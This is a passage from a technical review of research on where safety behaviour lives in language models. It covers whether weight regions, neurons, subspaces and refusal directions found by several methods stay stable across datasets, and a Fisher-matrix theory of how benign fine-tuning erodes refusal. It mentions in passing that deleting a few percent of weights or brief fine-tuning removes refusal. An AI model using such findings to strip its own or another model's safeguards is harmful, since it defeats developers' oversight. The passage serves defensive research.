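A method that keeps the top 1% of weights will always return 1% of the weights, whether or not the model has a distinct safety mechanism. The same goes for methods that keep the strongest directions in a weight update or the neurons that respond most to harmful prompts. Two studies therefore tested what such methods find, and both got largely negative results. Li and colleagues checked whether different harmful prompts lead to the same region, and Ponkshe and colleagues checked whether the directions along which alignment changes a model's weights are specific to safety.

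### Four region finders and ten datasets

Li and colleagues tested SNIP and Wanda, which score individual weights, and three methods that work with other units.

SafeNeuron treats each row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron. For every harmful prompt, it measures how much removing each neuron changes the model's internal representation, then lists the 1,000 or 2,000 highest-scoring neurons in each matrix. Its safety region contains the neurons that appear consistently in these lists across the harmful prompts.

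In *NLSR*, Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) look for a region inside LoRA updates. They train a weaker safety update $W_0$ and a stronger one $W_a$, then exaggerate the difference between them by computing $(1+\beta)W_a - \beta W_0$. The region consists of the largest entries of the two LoRA matrices after a low-rank compression similar to ActSVD. Li and colleagues kept the top 20%.

SafeLayer looks for a range of consecutive layers. It first compares activations for pairs of prompts to find the layers where those for a harmful and a harmless prompt begin to differ more than those for two harmless prompts. It then multiplies the weights in a candidate range by a constant and counts how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The range ends at the layer where scaling changes that count the most.

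For each of the other methods, Li and colleagues assembled ten datasets of equal size: the one from the method's original paper and nine samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of questions and answers labeled for harm. They found a region with each dataset and compared the ten regions $\mathcal{S}_0,\dots,\mathcal{S}_9$ by intersection over union (IoU),

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|\mathcal{S}_0\cap\dots\cap\mathcal{S}_9|}{|\mathcal{S}_0\cup\dots\cup\mathcal{S}_9|}.$$

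The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of weights that all ten datasets select by the number that at least one selects. For two regions, this ratio is the Jaccard index. They then subtracted a utility region, found with harmless Alpaca instructions, and measured the overlap again.

| Method | Unit | IoU | IoU after subtracting utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weight | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
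| Wanda | Single weight | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Row or column | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | LoRA entry | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The ranges cover three or four models per method, each with 7 to 13 billion parameters. For SNIP and Wanda, they also cover several cutoffs. Li and colleagues describe the overlap as low to moderate and conclude that the methods find patterns specific to each dataset.

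That conclusion slightly understates the stability shown in the middle column, because ten-way IoU can be low even when the regions share most of their weights. If all ten regions have 80% of their weights in common and the other 20% of each appears in no other region, the intersection is 0.8 of a region and the union is $0.8 + 10\times 0.2 = 2.8$ regions, so the IoU is 0.29. Any two of these regions would have an IoU of 0.67. SNIP's ten-way IoU for the top 1% of weights in Llama-2-7b-Chat is also 0.29. Depending on how the remaining weights overlap, ten regions of equal size with that IoU could all share anywhere from 31% to 80% of their weights. Ten random selections of 1% would almost certainly not share even one weight, so SNIP does find something repeatable.

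The right-hand column is more damaging, and it is the one that applies to the safety region of Wei and colleagues, who also subtracted utility. In Llama-2-7b-Chat, subtracting the top 2% of utility weights lowered SNIP's overlap (IoU) from 0.29 to 0.18. The overlap fell because the weights selected with all ten datasets were more often ones that also matter for ordinary answers, so the subtraction removed a larger share of them than of the other weights.

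Wanda's overlap may have been high to begin with because its formula uses the size of a weight, which does not depend on the prompt, and the size of its inputs, a few of which are very large on nearly any text. Some weights should therefore rank near the top for both harmful and harmless prompts.

### What changes the region

A region can look stable as datasets are added only because the datasets are alike. Li and colleagues showed this with SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When they began with the original dataset and added the PKU-SafeRLHF samples one at a time, the overlap between the located regions seemed to settle, and the last sample lowered it by only 3.3%. When they began with the samples and added the original dataset last, the overlap fell by 23.7% at that step. The nine samples had almost the same average meaning, as measured by a text-embedding model, and the original dataset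 differed slightly. A researcher who drew every dataset from one source would have concluded that the region had converged.

They also built datasets that each covered one kind of harm, such as drugs, cybercrime or human trafficking. For SNIP and Wanda, datasets with more similar meanings gave more similar regions, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. Each correlation comes from only ten pairs of datasets, and the one for SNIP on the smaller Llama 2 model could be due to chance. For SafeNeuron the correlations were weak, at 0.12 to 0.28, so the topic of the prompts explains little of the variation in its regions.

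NLSR's overlap of 0.01 on Mistral may have little to do with safety. NLSR's regions are sets of positions in the LoRA matrices $B$ and $A$, and many different pairs of matrices have the same product. For example, swapping two columns of $B$ and the corresponding two rows of $A$ moves the marked positions but leaves $BA$ unchanged. Two training runs could therefore change the model in the same way and still yield regions with little in common. Comparing the products $BA$ would avoid this problem.

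Li and colleagues reproduced the first stage of SafeLayer but not the second. They repeated the activation comparison with ten sets of harmful questions in four models, and each time the activations for harmful and harmless prompts began to diverge at about the same layers. For the second stage, SafeLayer's developers had not released the code that counts refusals, so Li and colleagues used keyword matching and a GPT-4 judge. Neither method reproduced the published results. The judge agreed closely with human labels, but a different definition of refusal could still explain some of the discrepancy.

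Changing the dataset in the second stage, which changes weights, also changed which layers the method identified. For Llama 3, the effect of scaling peaked when the range ended at layer 13, 16 or 28, depending on which harmless requests the researchers used. For Llama 2, two of the datasets gave several peaks each, which does not fit a single continuous block of safety layers. Only the stage that reads activations gave consistent results across datasets.

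### Alignment directions and ordinary learning

Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether the directions along which alignment changes a model are specific to safety, using five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. If they are, harmful fine-tuning should act mainly along those directions, and harmless fine-tuning should mostly avoid them.

They took the change in each weight matrix from the base model to the aligned one, applied SVD, and kept the $k$ strongest output directions $U_k$. They also tried using the weight change from training some of the base models only on safe responses from BeaverTails. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. With $P_k = U_kU_k^{\top}$, they split each fine-tuning update $\Delta_T$ into the part along the directions in $U_k$, $P_k\Delta_T$, and the remainder, $(I-P_k)\Delta_T$.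 Adding only one part to the aligned model shows how much of the new behavior depends on that part.

They also measured how much of the update lies along the chosen directions, using the energy-kept ratio

$$\mathcal{E}_k = \frac{\|P_k\Delta_T\|_F^2}{\|\Delta_T\|_F^2},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. An update of length 3 along a kept direction and 4 along a dropped one keeps $9/25 = 36\%$ of its energy. The ratio rose steadily with the number of directions kept, and it was about the same for harmful updates, mathematics updates and random directions. Harmful fine-tuning therefore did not concentrate in the alignment directions.

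The behavioral results varied more. The table shows how much of the effect of full fine-tuning remained, calculated from the scores in their paper, when Ponkshe and colleagues kept only half of the possible directions, either the strongest alignment directions or random ones. For example, harmful fine-tuning raised Llama 2's average harm score from 1.74 to 3.41 on a scale from 1 to 5. The part along the top alignment directions raised it to 2.61, producing 52% of the full increase.

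| Model | Math gain, alignment directions | Math gain, random directions | Harm increase, alignment directions | Harm increase, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52% | 39% | 56% | 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29% | 14% | 44% | 22% |

In every model, the alignment directions kept more of both effects than random directions with similar energy. Ponkshe and colleagues infer that any update in these directions changes behavior strongly, whatever the update teaches. That inference is reasonable, but their claim that the directions amplify both kinds of learning "equally" is too strong. In four of the five models, the advantage over random directions was larger for harmful learning. The mathematics figures are rough, since accuracy in the 7B Qwen model rose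 by only seven points. Still, the directions may be partly linked to safety, or to chat behavior in general, which harmful training affects more than mathematics training does.

A partial link would not be enough to filter out harm without also reducing other abilities. Ponkshe and colleagues also fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data, then removed the part of the update along the alignment directions. This reduced both harmfulness and mathematics accuracy. Removing the alignment directions reduced harmfulness by a similar amount to removing random directions, but lowered mathematics accuracy more.

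The researchers ruled out some simple explanations for their results. In the two models they checked, MMLU scores barely changed after projection, and the models still refused only 3% to 6% of harmless requests. The results also held when the researchers trained a Llama model for safety with DPO and when they projected single layers of a Qwen model.

### Comparing the updates with one another

A safety subspace could still exist outside the strongest alignment directions, so Ponkshe and colleagues compared the updates directly. For each of two updates, they kept just enough of the strongest directions to capture a chosen share of the energy, such as 90%. If $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ contain those directions, $k_V$ and $k_W$ in number, the Mode Subspace Overlap (MSO) is

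$$\mathrm{MSO} = \frac{\|Q_V^{\top}Q_W\|_F^2}{\min(k_V,k_W)}.$$

This is the average squared cosine that Wei and colleagues used to compare safety and utility directions, except that here the energy threshold sets the number of directions. Two random subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space would score $\max(k_V,k_W)/d$ on average.

All pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. In the aligned models, the largest overlap was between the harmful and mathematics updates, and in the models trained only on safe responses, it was between the safety and mathematics updates. If alignment and harmful fine-tuning acted on a common safety subspace in opposite ways, their updates should have overlapped the most.

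This is good evidence against a subspace that separates safety updates from others by their output directions. However, MSO compares only those directions, so it ignores which inputs each update responds to. For example, if the rank-one update $b\,a_1^{\top}$ responds to harmful requests and $b\,a_2^{\top}$ responds to mathematics problems, their MSO is still 1 because they share the output direction $b$. The small transformers of Jain and colleagues learned refusal partly through this kind of dependence on the input, which this comparison could not have detected.

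### Shared activations and a separating direction

Ponkshe and colleagues then applied MSO to activations. They recorded activations at the last generated token for 5,000 mathematics prompts and for 5,000 harmful prompts each from BeaverTails and ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements. Activations from the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from the mathematics prompts. The result was the same with earlier tokens and with harmless prompts closer in style to the harmful ones. They conclude that activation space has no distinct safety subspace either.

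This need not conflict with the finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction can switch refusal on and off in each of 13 models. MSO compares the directions that carry most of the energy, and the direction that separates two sets of prompts can carry very little of it.

In a hypothetical example, each activation has three entries that vary independently. For both harmless and harmful prompts, the first two have mean 0 and variance 100, and the third has variance 0.1. The two sets of prompts differ only in the third entry's mean, which is 0 for harmless prompts and 3 for harmful ones. The energy along each axis is the variance plus the squared mean.

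| | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 | Share of energy on axes 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 99.95% |
| Harmful | 100 | 100 | 9.1 | 95.6% |

At a threshold of 90%, both sets keep axes 1 and 2, so the MSO is 1. Yet a cut at 1.5 on the third axis separates the sets almost perfectly, because each mean lies nearly five standard deviations from the cut. Difference-in-means gives $(0,0,3)$, which lies along the axis that MSO discarded. At a threshold of 99%, the harmful set keeps all three axes and the harmless set keeps two, but the MSO is still 1 because the larger subspace contains the smaller.

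MSO can also miss a direction that carries substantial energy, because a subspace has no sign. In *RAS*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine between a refusal direction and the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the end of the prompt, which averaged 0.37 for harmful prompts and −0.38 for harmless ones. The squared cosine is the share of an activation's squared length that lies along the direction, so that share averages at least 13% in both sets. MSO ignores sign, so it treats the two sets as sharing this direction even though their average cosines have opposite signs. The measurement comes from a different model and token position, so it can't show which explanation applies to the models Ponkshe and colleagues tested.

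In an appendix, they argue that their results are compatible with successful steering. In their view, experiments like those of Arditi and colleagues show that a given model has directions at particular layers to which refusal is highly sensitive. These experiments do not show that the model has a subspace that is unique to safety, can be edited without affecting other abilities, and survives fine-tuning.

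This distinction is fair, and their evidence fits the narrower claim well, but it does not support the statement in the paper's conclusion that safety alignment "is not linearly separable" in language models. Two sets of activations can be linearly separable even when their main subspaces coincide, as the example shows. Accurate linear probes, like those Wei and colleagues trained on attention heads, are direct evidence that harmful and harmless prompts often are separable.

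### Redundant regions and arbitrary cutoffs

Low overlap between regions also has several possible explanations. Li and colleagues suggest that safety may depend on different parts of the network for different inputs, that a real safety region may have a blurred boundary, or that other neurons may take over when someone freezes the region. They describe their study as a diagnosis of how consistent the methods are and do not dispute that the methods have worked in particular settings.

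Blurred boundaries can lower the measured overlap because small differences in score determine which weights make the cutoff. Suppose two datasets give five weights the scores $(10, 9, 5.1, 5.0, 1)$ and $(10, 9, 5.0, 5.1, 1)$. The top three are weights 1, 2 and 3 for one dataset and 1, 2 and 4 for the other, so the IoU is 0.5, even though the cosine similarity of the two lists of scores is above 0.999. SNIP's overlap in Llama-2-7b-Chat rose from 0.29 to 0.42 when Li and colleagues raised the cutoff from 1% to 9%. This is weak evidence that blurred boundaries explain the low overlap, since any two regions must overlap completely once they include every weight. Correlating the full lists of scores would be a better test.

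Redundancy is also plausible. SafeSeek used learned masks to find two quite different deletions that each made the same Llama model comply. If deleting any one of several sets of weights can disable refusal, two datasets may lead to different sets without either being a mistake.

Yi and colleagues provide some evidence that regions can still be useful when they match imperfectly. After fine-tuning had raised a Llama 3 model's harmfulness score to 56.6%, they used values from a safer model to repair different sets of weights. Repairing random weights lowered the score to 46.1%, while repairing the weights marked by Wanda, SNIP and their own method lowered it to 31.4%, 30.1% and 20.4%, respectively.

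They also report that the three methods' regions overlapped by more than 0.6. The regions in that comparison covered 30% of the weights, so the overlap expected by chance is 0.3. The methods used the same kind of data, so their agreement is only weak evidence that new harmful prompts would give the same result.

In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a region stays useful as the model changes. They used probes to find neurons associated with harm in ten models. They then took fine-tuned versions of those models and gave them new safety training that could change only those neurons. The average attack success rate fell from 53.8% to 0.8%, so the neurons were still good places to train refusal after the models had been specialized in areas such as medicine, finance or Korean. This does not show that the neurons produced the models' original refusals, because new training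 can give neurons a role they did not have before.

If redundancy makes the regions from two datasets interchangeable, deleting either one should end refusal on both sets of prompts, with a similar loss of utility. IoU cannot test this prediction. Li and colleagues compared lists of weights without deleting them, and they leave the relation between overlap and safety behavior to future work.

### Controlling false selections

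Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tripwire*, try to select neurons more rigorously. They object that when a probe has thousands of inputs but is fitted to only a few hundred prompts, many sets of weights fit equally well, so a large weight does not reliably identify an important neuron. They instead test each MLP neuron separately, using 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary instructions and 200 questions from MMLU.

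A neuron must first be more active on harmful prompts than on ordinary instructions. It must then pass Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its estimated uncertainty,

$$t = \frac{\mu_h-\mu_s}{\sqrt{(v_h+v_s)/200}}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation on the harmful ($h$) and ordinary ($s$) prompts, and 200 is the number of prompts in each set. Qwen2.5-7B has about 1.06 million neurons by the paper's count, so even if none truly differed between the two sets, testing each one at a 5% significance level would flag about 53,000 by chance.

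The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits such false discoveries. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha.$$

It then accepts the first $k$ neurons. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and under standard assumptions, at most 5% of the accepted neurons should be false discoveries on average.

The last filter addresses specificity. If $\mu_u$ is a neuron's average activation on the MMLU questions, the ratio

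$$\rho = \frac{\mu_u-\mu_s}{\mu_h-\mu_s}$$

places those questions on a scale from ordinary (0) to harmful (1). A neuron with averages of 1 on ordinary instructions, 5 on harmful prompts and 2 on MMLU has a ratio of 0.25 and stays. If its MMLU average were 4, the ratio would be 0.75 and the method would drop it, because the limit is 0.5. Tripwire ranks the remaining neurons by how well each one separates harmful from ordinary prompts, and keeps a fixed number.

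The Tripwire neurons seem better chosen than those selected with a probe. Zhao, Li and colleagues held each set at its average value for harmful prompts, which should trigger refusal. In Qwen2.5-7B, doing this with about 2,500 Tripwire neurons lowered the attack success rate from 24.1% to 1.7%. Using 9,664 probe-selected neurons lowered it to 2.6% and reduced the quality of ordinary answers slightly more.

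The paper's phrase "statistically certified safety neurons" implies a stronger guarantee than the test provides. A false discovery here is a neuron whose average activation does not really differ between the two sets of prompts. The paper notes that harmful and ordinary prompts differ statistically on almost every neuron, so this test probably removes few candidates, and most of the selection must come from the specificity filter, the ranking and the fixed number. A neuron that responds to one benchmark's typical wording would also pass the test. Zhao, Li and colleagues did not repeat the selection with a different harmful dataset, so Tripwire doesn't yet answer the objection from Li and colleagues.

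### Have refusal directions passed the same test?

Most checks on refusal directions have been easier to pass than the one Li and colleagues applied to weights. Nguyen and colleagues recomputed their directions 64 times by resampling from one pool of 256 prompts. The cosine similarities stayed above 0.9, except in some early and middle layers of the trained Qwen3-8B models, where they fell to between 0.7 and 0.8. Resampling one pool shows that the direction doesn't depend on a few unusual prompts, but it doesn't test whether the direction would change with prompts from a different source.

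Joad and colleagues made a similar check within each category of refusal, using separate samples of 32 refused and 32 answered prompts. Directions from the same category typically had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, and directions from different categories were consistently less alike. A few dozen prompts are therefore enough to estimate a direction precisely, but the direction depends on the kind of refusal in the sample. Li and colleagues' samples from PKU-SafeRLHF similarly agreed well with one another and less well with a dataset from elsewhere.

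Huang and colleagues came closest to a cross-dataset test. They wrote five separate sets of 11 harmful and 11 harmless prompts and computed a direction from each set in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The cosine similarity between directions, averaged over layers 22 to 30, ranged from 0.888 to 0.974 across the ten pairs, with a mean of 0.939. The directions also transferred between sets, as harmful and jailbreak prompts aligned almost as closely with directions from the other sets (0.287 on average) as with the direction from their own (0.298).

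These results are encouraging, but they cover one model, and one team wrote all the prompts. If the harmful prompts shared a feature besides harm, such as similar phrasing, that would make the five directions more alike. Huang and colleagues also don't assume that their direction separates refusal from the recognition of harm, so even a stable direction could mix the two.

The cosine of 0.94 for directions and the IoU of 0.3 for weights are not directly comparable, so they do not show that activations give the more stable answer. In the example with five scores, the same pair of lists had a cosine above 0.999 and an IoU of 0.5. A fair comparison would use the same models, the same harmful datasets, including some limited to a single kind of harm, and the same statistic for weight scores and activation directions. It would also test whether a region or direction found with one dataset controls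 refusal on the others.

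## Predicting safety loss from changes in the weights

Fine-tuning on 100 harmless Alpaca examples made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer three quarters of harmful requests. A random update to the weights should hardly ever affect refusal. If refusal depended on 1,000 directions in the weight space of a model with 7 billion parameters, a random update would put about one seven-millionth of its squared length along those directions. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to explain this difference and to predict which harmless datasets do the most damage.

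The puzzle arises only if safety is concentrated in a few directions in weight space to which refusals are unusually sensitive. Springer and colleagues cite the finding of Wei and colleagues that deleting about 3% of the weights ends refusal, but that is a weaker kind of concentration. In a model with 7 billion weights, 3% is 210 million, and a random update would put about 3% of its squared length in those weights.

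### Random steps and the safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that small random changes to a model's weights do little harm to its safety. They moved the weights of four chat models along random directions and tested each model on 80 harmful requests at every step. They scaled each direction to the size of the layer it changed, so a step of 0.5 added noise half as large as the layer's own weights. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed close to its original value for small steps, then rose almost vertically. They called the flat region a safety basin. Scores on general knowledge, by contrast, peaked at the original weights and declined gradually.

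They also proposed a score, VISAGE, for measuring a model's risk before fine-tuning. It averages 100 − ASR over random steps between −0.5 and 0.5. The formula leaves out steps where the ASR reaches 100%, so a model with an ASR of 0% inside its basin and 100% outside would score 100 however narrow the basin was. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and suggest width as a measure for later work. Width seems to matter more for predicting how easily fine-tuning moves a model out of the basin.

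The test of whether VISAGE predicts safety loss used only two models. Llama 2, with a VISAGE score of 85.3, should have stayed safer than Vicuna, with 73.3. After fine-tuning on 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 complied with 85.2%, 90.2% and 95.4% of 520 harmful requests, and Vicuna with 89.2%, 94.0% and 96.7%. The predicted order was correct, but chance alone would get it right half the time, and the gaps are only 1 to 4 percentage points. VISAGE also depends on the system prompt as well as the weights. Removing the default prompt from one version of Mistral lowered its score from 74.1 to 20.8. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) still uses VISAGE to compare defenses, and *AsFT* (2025) applies the underlying idea by trying to keep updates inside the basin.

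### Measuring sensitivity with the Fisher matrix

Springer and colleagues replaced random sampling with a calculation. Let $D$ be a collection of prompts with ideal responses, such as harmful requests with refusals, and let $\theta^*$ be the weights before fine-tuning. They define the safety loss at new weights $\theta$ as the average drop in the log-probability of those responses,

$$\Delta u(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log\pi_{\theta^*}(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\theta}(y\mid x)\big].$$

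They assume that the original model already gives every response its ideal probability. No change can then improve it, so the slope of the loss at $\theta^*$ is zero and the first term that matters for a small update $\Delta\theta$ is quadratic:

$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta,\qquad F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)^{\top}\big].$$

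Each eigenvector of the Fisher information matrix $F$ is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue gives the curvature, or how steeply the loss grows in that direction. If two directions have eigenvalues of 100 and 0.01, a step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 along the first and 0.00005 along the second. The $d$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span what Springer and colleagues call the sensitive subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues studied the directions in which alignment moved the weights furthest, which may differ from the sensitive ones.

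For a random step of length $\eta$ in $n$ dimensions, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta u] \approx \frac{\eta^2}{2n}\,\mathrm{Tr}(F),$$

where the trace, $\mathrm{Tr}(F)$, is the sum of the eigenvalues. With 1,000 equally sensitive directions among 7 billion, a random step would have to be about 2,600 times as long as a step inside the sensitive subspace to do the same damage. A model can therefore have a wide basin in random directions and still lose its safety after a short move in the wrong one.

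### A path that bends

Fine-tuning follows the gradient of a new task's loss rather than a random direction. Let $g$ be that gradient at the starting weights. If $g$ has a component in the sensitive subspace, the weights move into the subspace in proportion to training time $t$, and the safety loss grows with $t^2$. Springer and colleagues focus on the less obvious case, in which the gradient starts out almost perpendicular to the subspace. Let $P$ be the projection onto the sensitive subspace. Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts.

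| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Low-rank sensitivity | The top $d$ eigenvalues of $F$ are at least $\lambda$, and the others sum to at most $\varepsilon$ |
| Initial orthogonality | $\lVert Pg\rVert \le \varepsilon$ |
| Curvature coupling | $\lVert F^{1/2}P\,(\nabla g)\,g\rVert \ge \gamma$ |

Curvature coupling does the work. The matrix $\nabla g$ holds the second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, so $(\nabla g)\,g$ describes how the gradient itself turns as the weights move along it. When training takes very small steps, the path is

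$$\theta(t)-\theta^* = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}(\nabla g)\,g + O(t^3).$$

The first term stays almost entirely outside the sensitive subspace. The second can point into it.

A toy model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows the effect. The fine-tuning loss is $-a-ab$, training starts from $a=b=0$, and refusal depends only on $b$, with a safety loss of $50b^2$. The first step changes only $a$. But once $a$ is positive, raising $b$ also lowers the fine-tuning loss, so training begins to move $b$. Under gradient flow, $b = \cosh t - 1$ at training time $t$, which is close to $t^2/2$ early on.

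| Training time $t$ | Sensitive weight $b$ | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0050 | 0.0013 |
| 0.2 | 0.0201 | 0.0201 |
| 0.4 | 0.0811 | 0.3286 |

Doubling the training time multiplies the safety loss by about 16. The first gradient has no component along $b$, so a developer who inspected it would have found nothing to remove. Blocking movement along $b$ at every step would have prevented the loss in the toy model, but in a real network the sensitive directions may also change during training.

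### The fourth-power bound and its limits

Springer and colleagues derive the general result by projecting the path onto the sensitive subspace. Under their condition, and leaving out a constant in front of $\varepsilon$,

$$\big\lVert F^{1/2}P(\theta(t)-\theta^*)\big\rVert \ge \tfrac{\gamma}{2}t^2 - \varepsilon t - O(t^3).$$

The safety loss is about half the square of the left side. If the first term on the right dominates, the loss is therefore at least about $\gamma^2t^4/8$, and doubling $t$ multiplies this bound by 16.

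The result applies only in a window early in training. Before $t$ reaches roughly $2\varepsilon/\gamma$, the small initial overlap can outweigh the curvature, and after the window, the neglected higher-order terms dominate. The analysis also assumes smooth functions and continuous gradient descent, whereas real training uses finite steps, random batches and optimizers that rescale the gradient. Springer and colleagues show that the original model doesn't have to be exactly optimal, as long as the quadratic formula still gives a lower bound on the loss, up to a cubic error.

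That cubic error leaves a gap in the proof. The full bound on the safety loss subtracts a term proportional to the cube of the update's total length, which grows with $t$. The bound has the form $\gamma^2t^4/8 - Ct^3$, which is negative, and therefore uninformative, for small $t$. The toy model avoids the problem because its safety loss is exactly quadratic. In a real model, the conclusion would follow under the additional assumption that the error depends only on movement inside the sensitive subspace.

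A second weak point is the rotation of the sensitive subspace during training. The main text describes its effect as a constant factor and lower-order corrections. In the appendix, however, rotation subtracts $\rho t^2$ from the drift, for some constant $\rho$, which is the same order as the main term. The fourth-power growth holds only if the coupling is strong enough to outweigh the rotation.

Springer and colleagues offer the law as an explanation for the sudden safety failures seen in practice. This is possible, but the law describes log-probabilities, and the failures usually appear in the ASR. A model that always picks its most likely answer refuses until compliance becomes more likely than refusal. Its ASR would therefore jump even if refusal's lead over compliance shrank steadily, so the jump doesn't favor a fourth power over a square or even a straight line.

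### How concentrated the curvature is

The first part of the condition is the easiest to check. Springer and colleagues took 100 safe responses from BeaverTails, computed each response's gradient separately for every weight matrix, and compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers with a random projection. In every layer, a few eigenvalues of the resulting Fisher matrix were much larger than the rest. Some of this concentration is automatic, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, whatever the responses are about. Only the decline among those 100 is informative, and they report no spectrum for an ordinary ability as a comparison.

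Guo and colleagues compared refusals with answers to science questions. For each block of weights, they calculated the largest eigenvalue's share of the sum of the 64 largest. The average share was 49% for refusals and 27% for science, and in the next-to-last layer it was 72% and 22%. This supports the idea that safety depends on fewer directions than other abilities. However, the wording of the responses may contribute to the difference. Refusals tend to resemble one another more than answers to science questions do, so their gradients should also be more alike.

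Extra safety training also reduced the curvature for refusals, lowering the largest eigenvalues about 100-fold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised the largest eigenvalue for refusals in the last layer's MLP output matrix by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 for science, while curvature in the middle layers kept falling. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes the last step from recognizing harm to refusing fragile again.

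Part of this pattern may only reflect how often the model refuses. The matrix is built from gradients of a fixed refusal, which shrink as the refusal becomes more likely. If the model chooses between two responses and gives the refusal probability $p$, the squared gradient with respect to the gap between their scores is $(1-p)^2$. Raising $p$ from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers it 100-fold. The refusals also came from the same dataset as the extra safety training, so the trained model should have assigned them especially high probability. Shrinking gradients would not explain why the curvature rose only in the last layers, which is the more interesting part of the finding.

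### The Overlap Score

To predict damage, Springer and colleagues apply the quadratic formula to the change in each weight matrix. They flatten the change $\Delta W$ into one long vector, compress it with the same random projection $R$ that they used for the Fisher matrix, and compute

$$\mathrm{OS} = \big(R\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W)\big)^{\top}F\,\big(R\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W)\big).$$

Apart from a factor of one half, this Overlap Score is the predicted safety loss from that matrix alone. Each layer's score is the average over its matrices.

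The researchers fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, with LoRA and, separately, by training all the weights. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the models' responses to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
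| Alpaca, 100 random | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics, 100 random | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Explicitly harmful | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

The paper says the harmfulness ratings confirm that degradation is unavoidable, because all fine-tuning made the models more harmful. However, two of the LoRA runs on Llama were rated 1.10, slightly less harmful than the original model at 1.11.

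With full fine-tuning, the two bad-advice datasets had Overlap Scores similar to those of the explicitly harmful data, while the harmless datasets had much lower scores. The paper shows the scores only in charts and gives no correlation coefficient, so it is hard to say how closely they correlate with the harmfulness ratings.

The score's important failure was on the 100 selected Alpaca examples, which an earlier method had picked because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. They contain ordinary instructions, yet they raised Llama's harmfulness rating to 3.70, compared with 1.76 for random Alpaca examples. The score did not clearly separate them from the harmless datasets, even though data that looks harmless but breaks safety is the puzzle the theory set out to solve. Springer and colleagues also label the bad advice "seemingly benign", but a reader could see that it is bad.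 The mathematics data may be a similar failure in Qwen, where it raised harmfulness to 3.42 although the paper groups it with the low-overlap sets.

They suggest that noise from the random projection could explain the miss, which is plausible. Compressing two vectors to 4,096 numbers each adds an error of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, to the cosine between them. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, two random directions typically have a cosine of only 0.0002. An update's overlap with a sensitive direction could therefore be many times larger than chance and still be too small to detect.

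The score also showed no clear relation to harmfulness under LoRA. Springer and colleagues count this as support for their view that the way an update is parametrized matters, but it is better read as a failed prediction. They suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, which make the original Fisher matrix a poor predictor. However, the quadratic formula depends only on the size and direction of the weight change, so it should work for any small update, including a LoRA update. Its failure suggests that the updates were too large for the approximation, or that scoring each matrix separately loses too much information.

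### Forecasts made before training

The paper presents the Overlap Score as a way to assess risk before deployment, and says it needs only the fine-tuning data and a precomputed Fisher matrix. But the formula also contains $\Delta W$, the change in the weights, which exists only once someone has trained the model. A developer could run the safety tests at that point, so the score would mainly be useful for catching failures that the tests don't cover, or as a warning during a long training run.

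The coupling $\gamma$ could in principle give a true forecast, since it depends only on quantities at the starting weights. Springer and colleagues recommend estimating it before training, yet they did not measure it, and they describe the second-order calculation as computationally prohibitive. That is true of the full matrix $\nabla g$, which has $n^2$ entries. The condition needs only the product $(\nabla g)\,g$, and two gradient calculations can approximate this:

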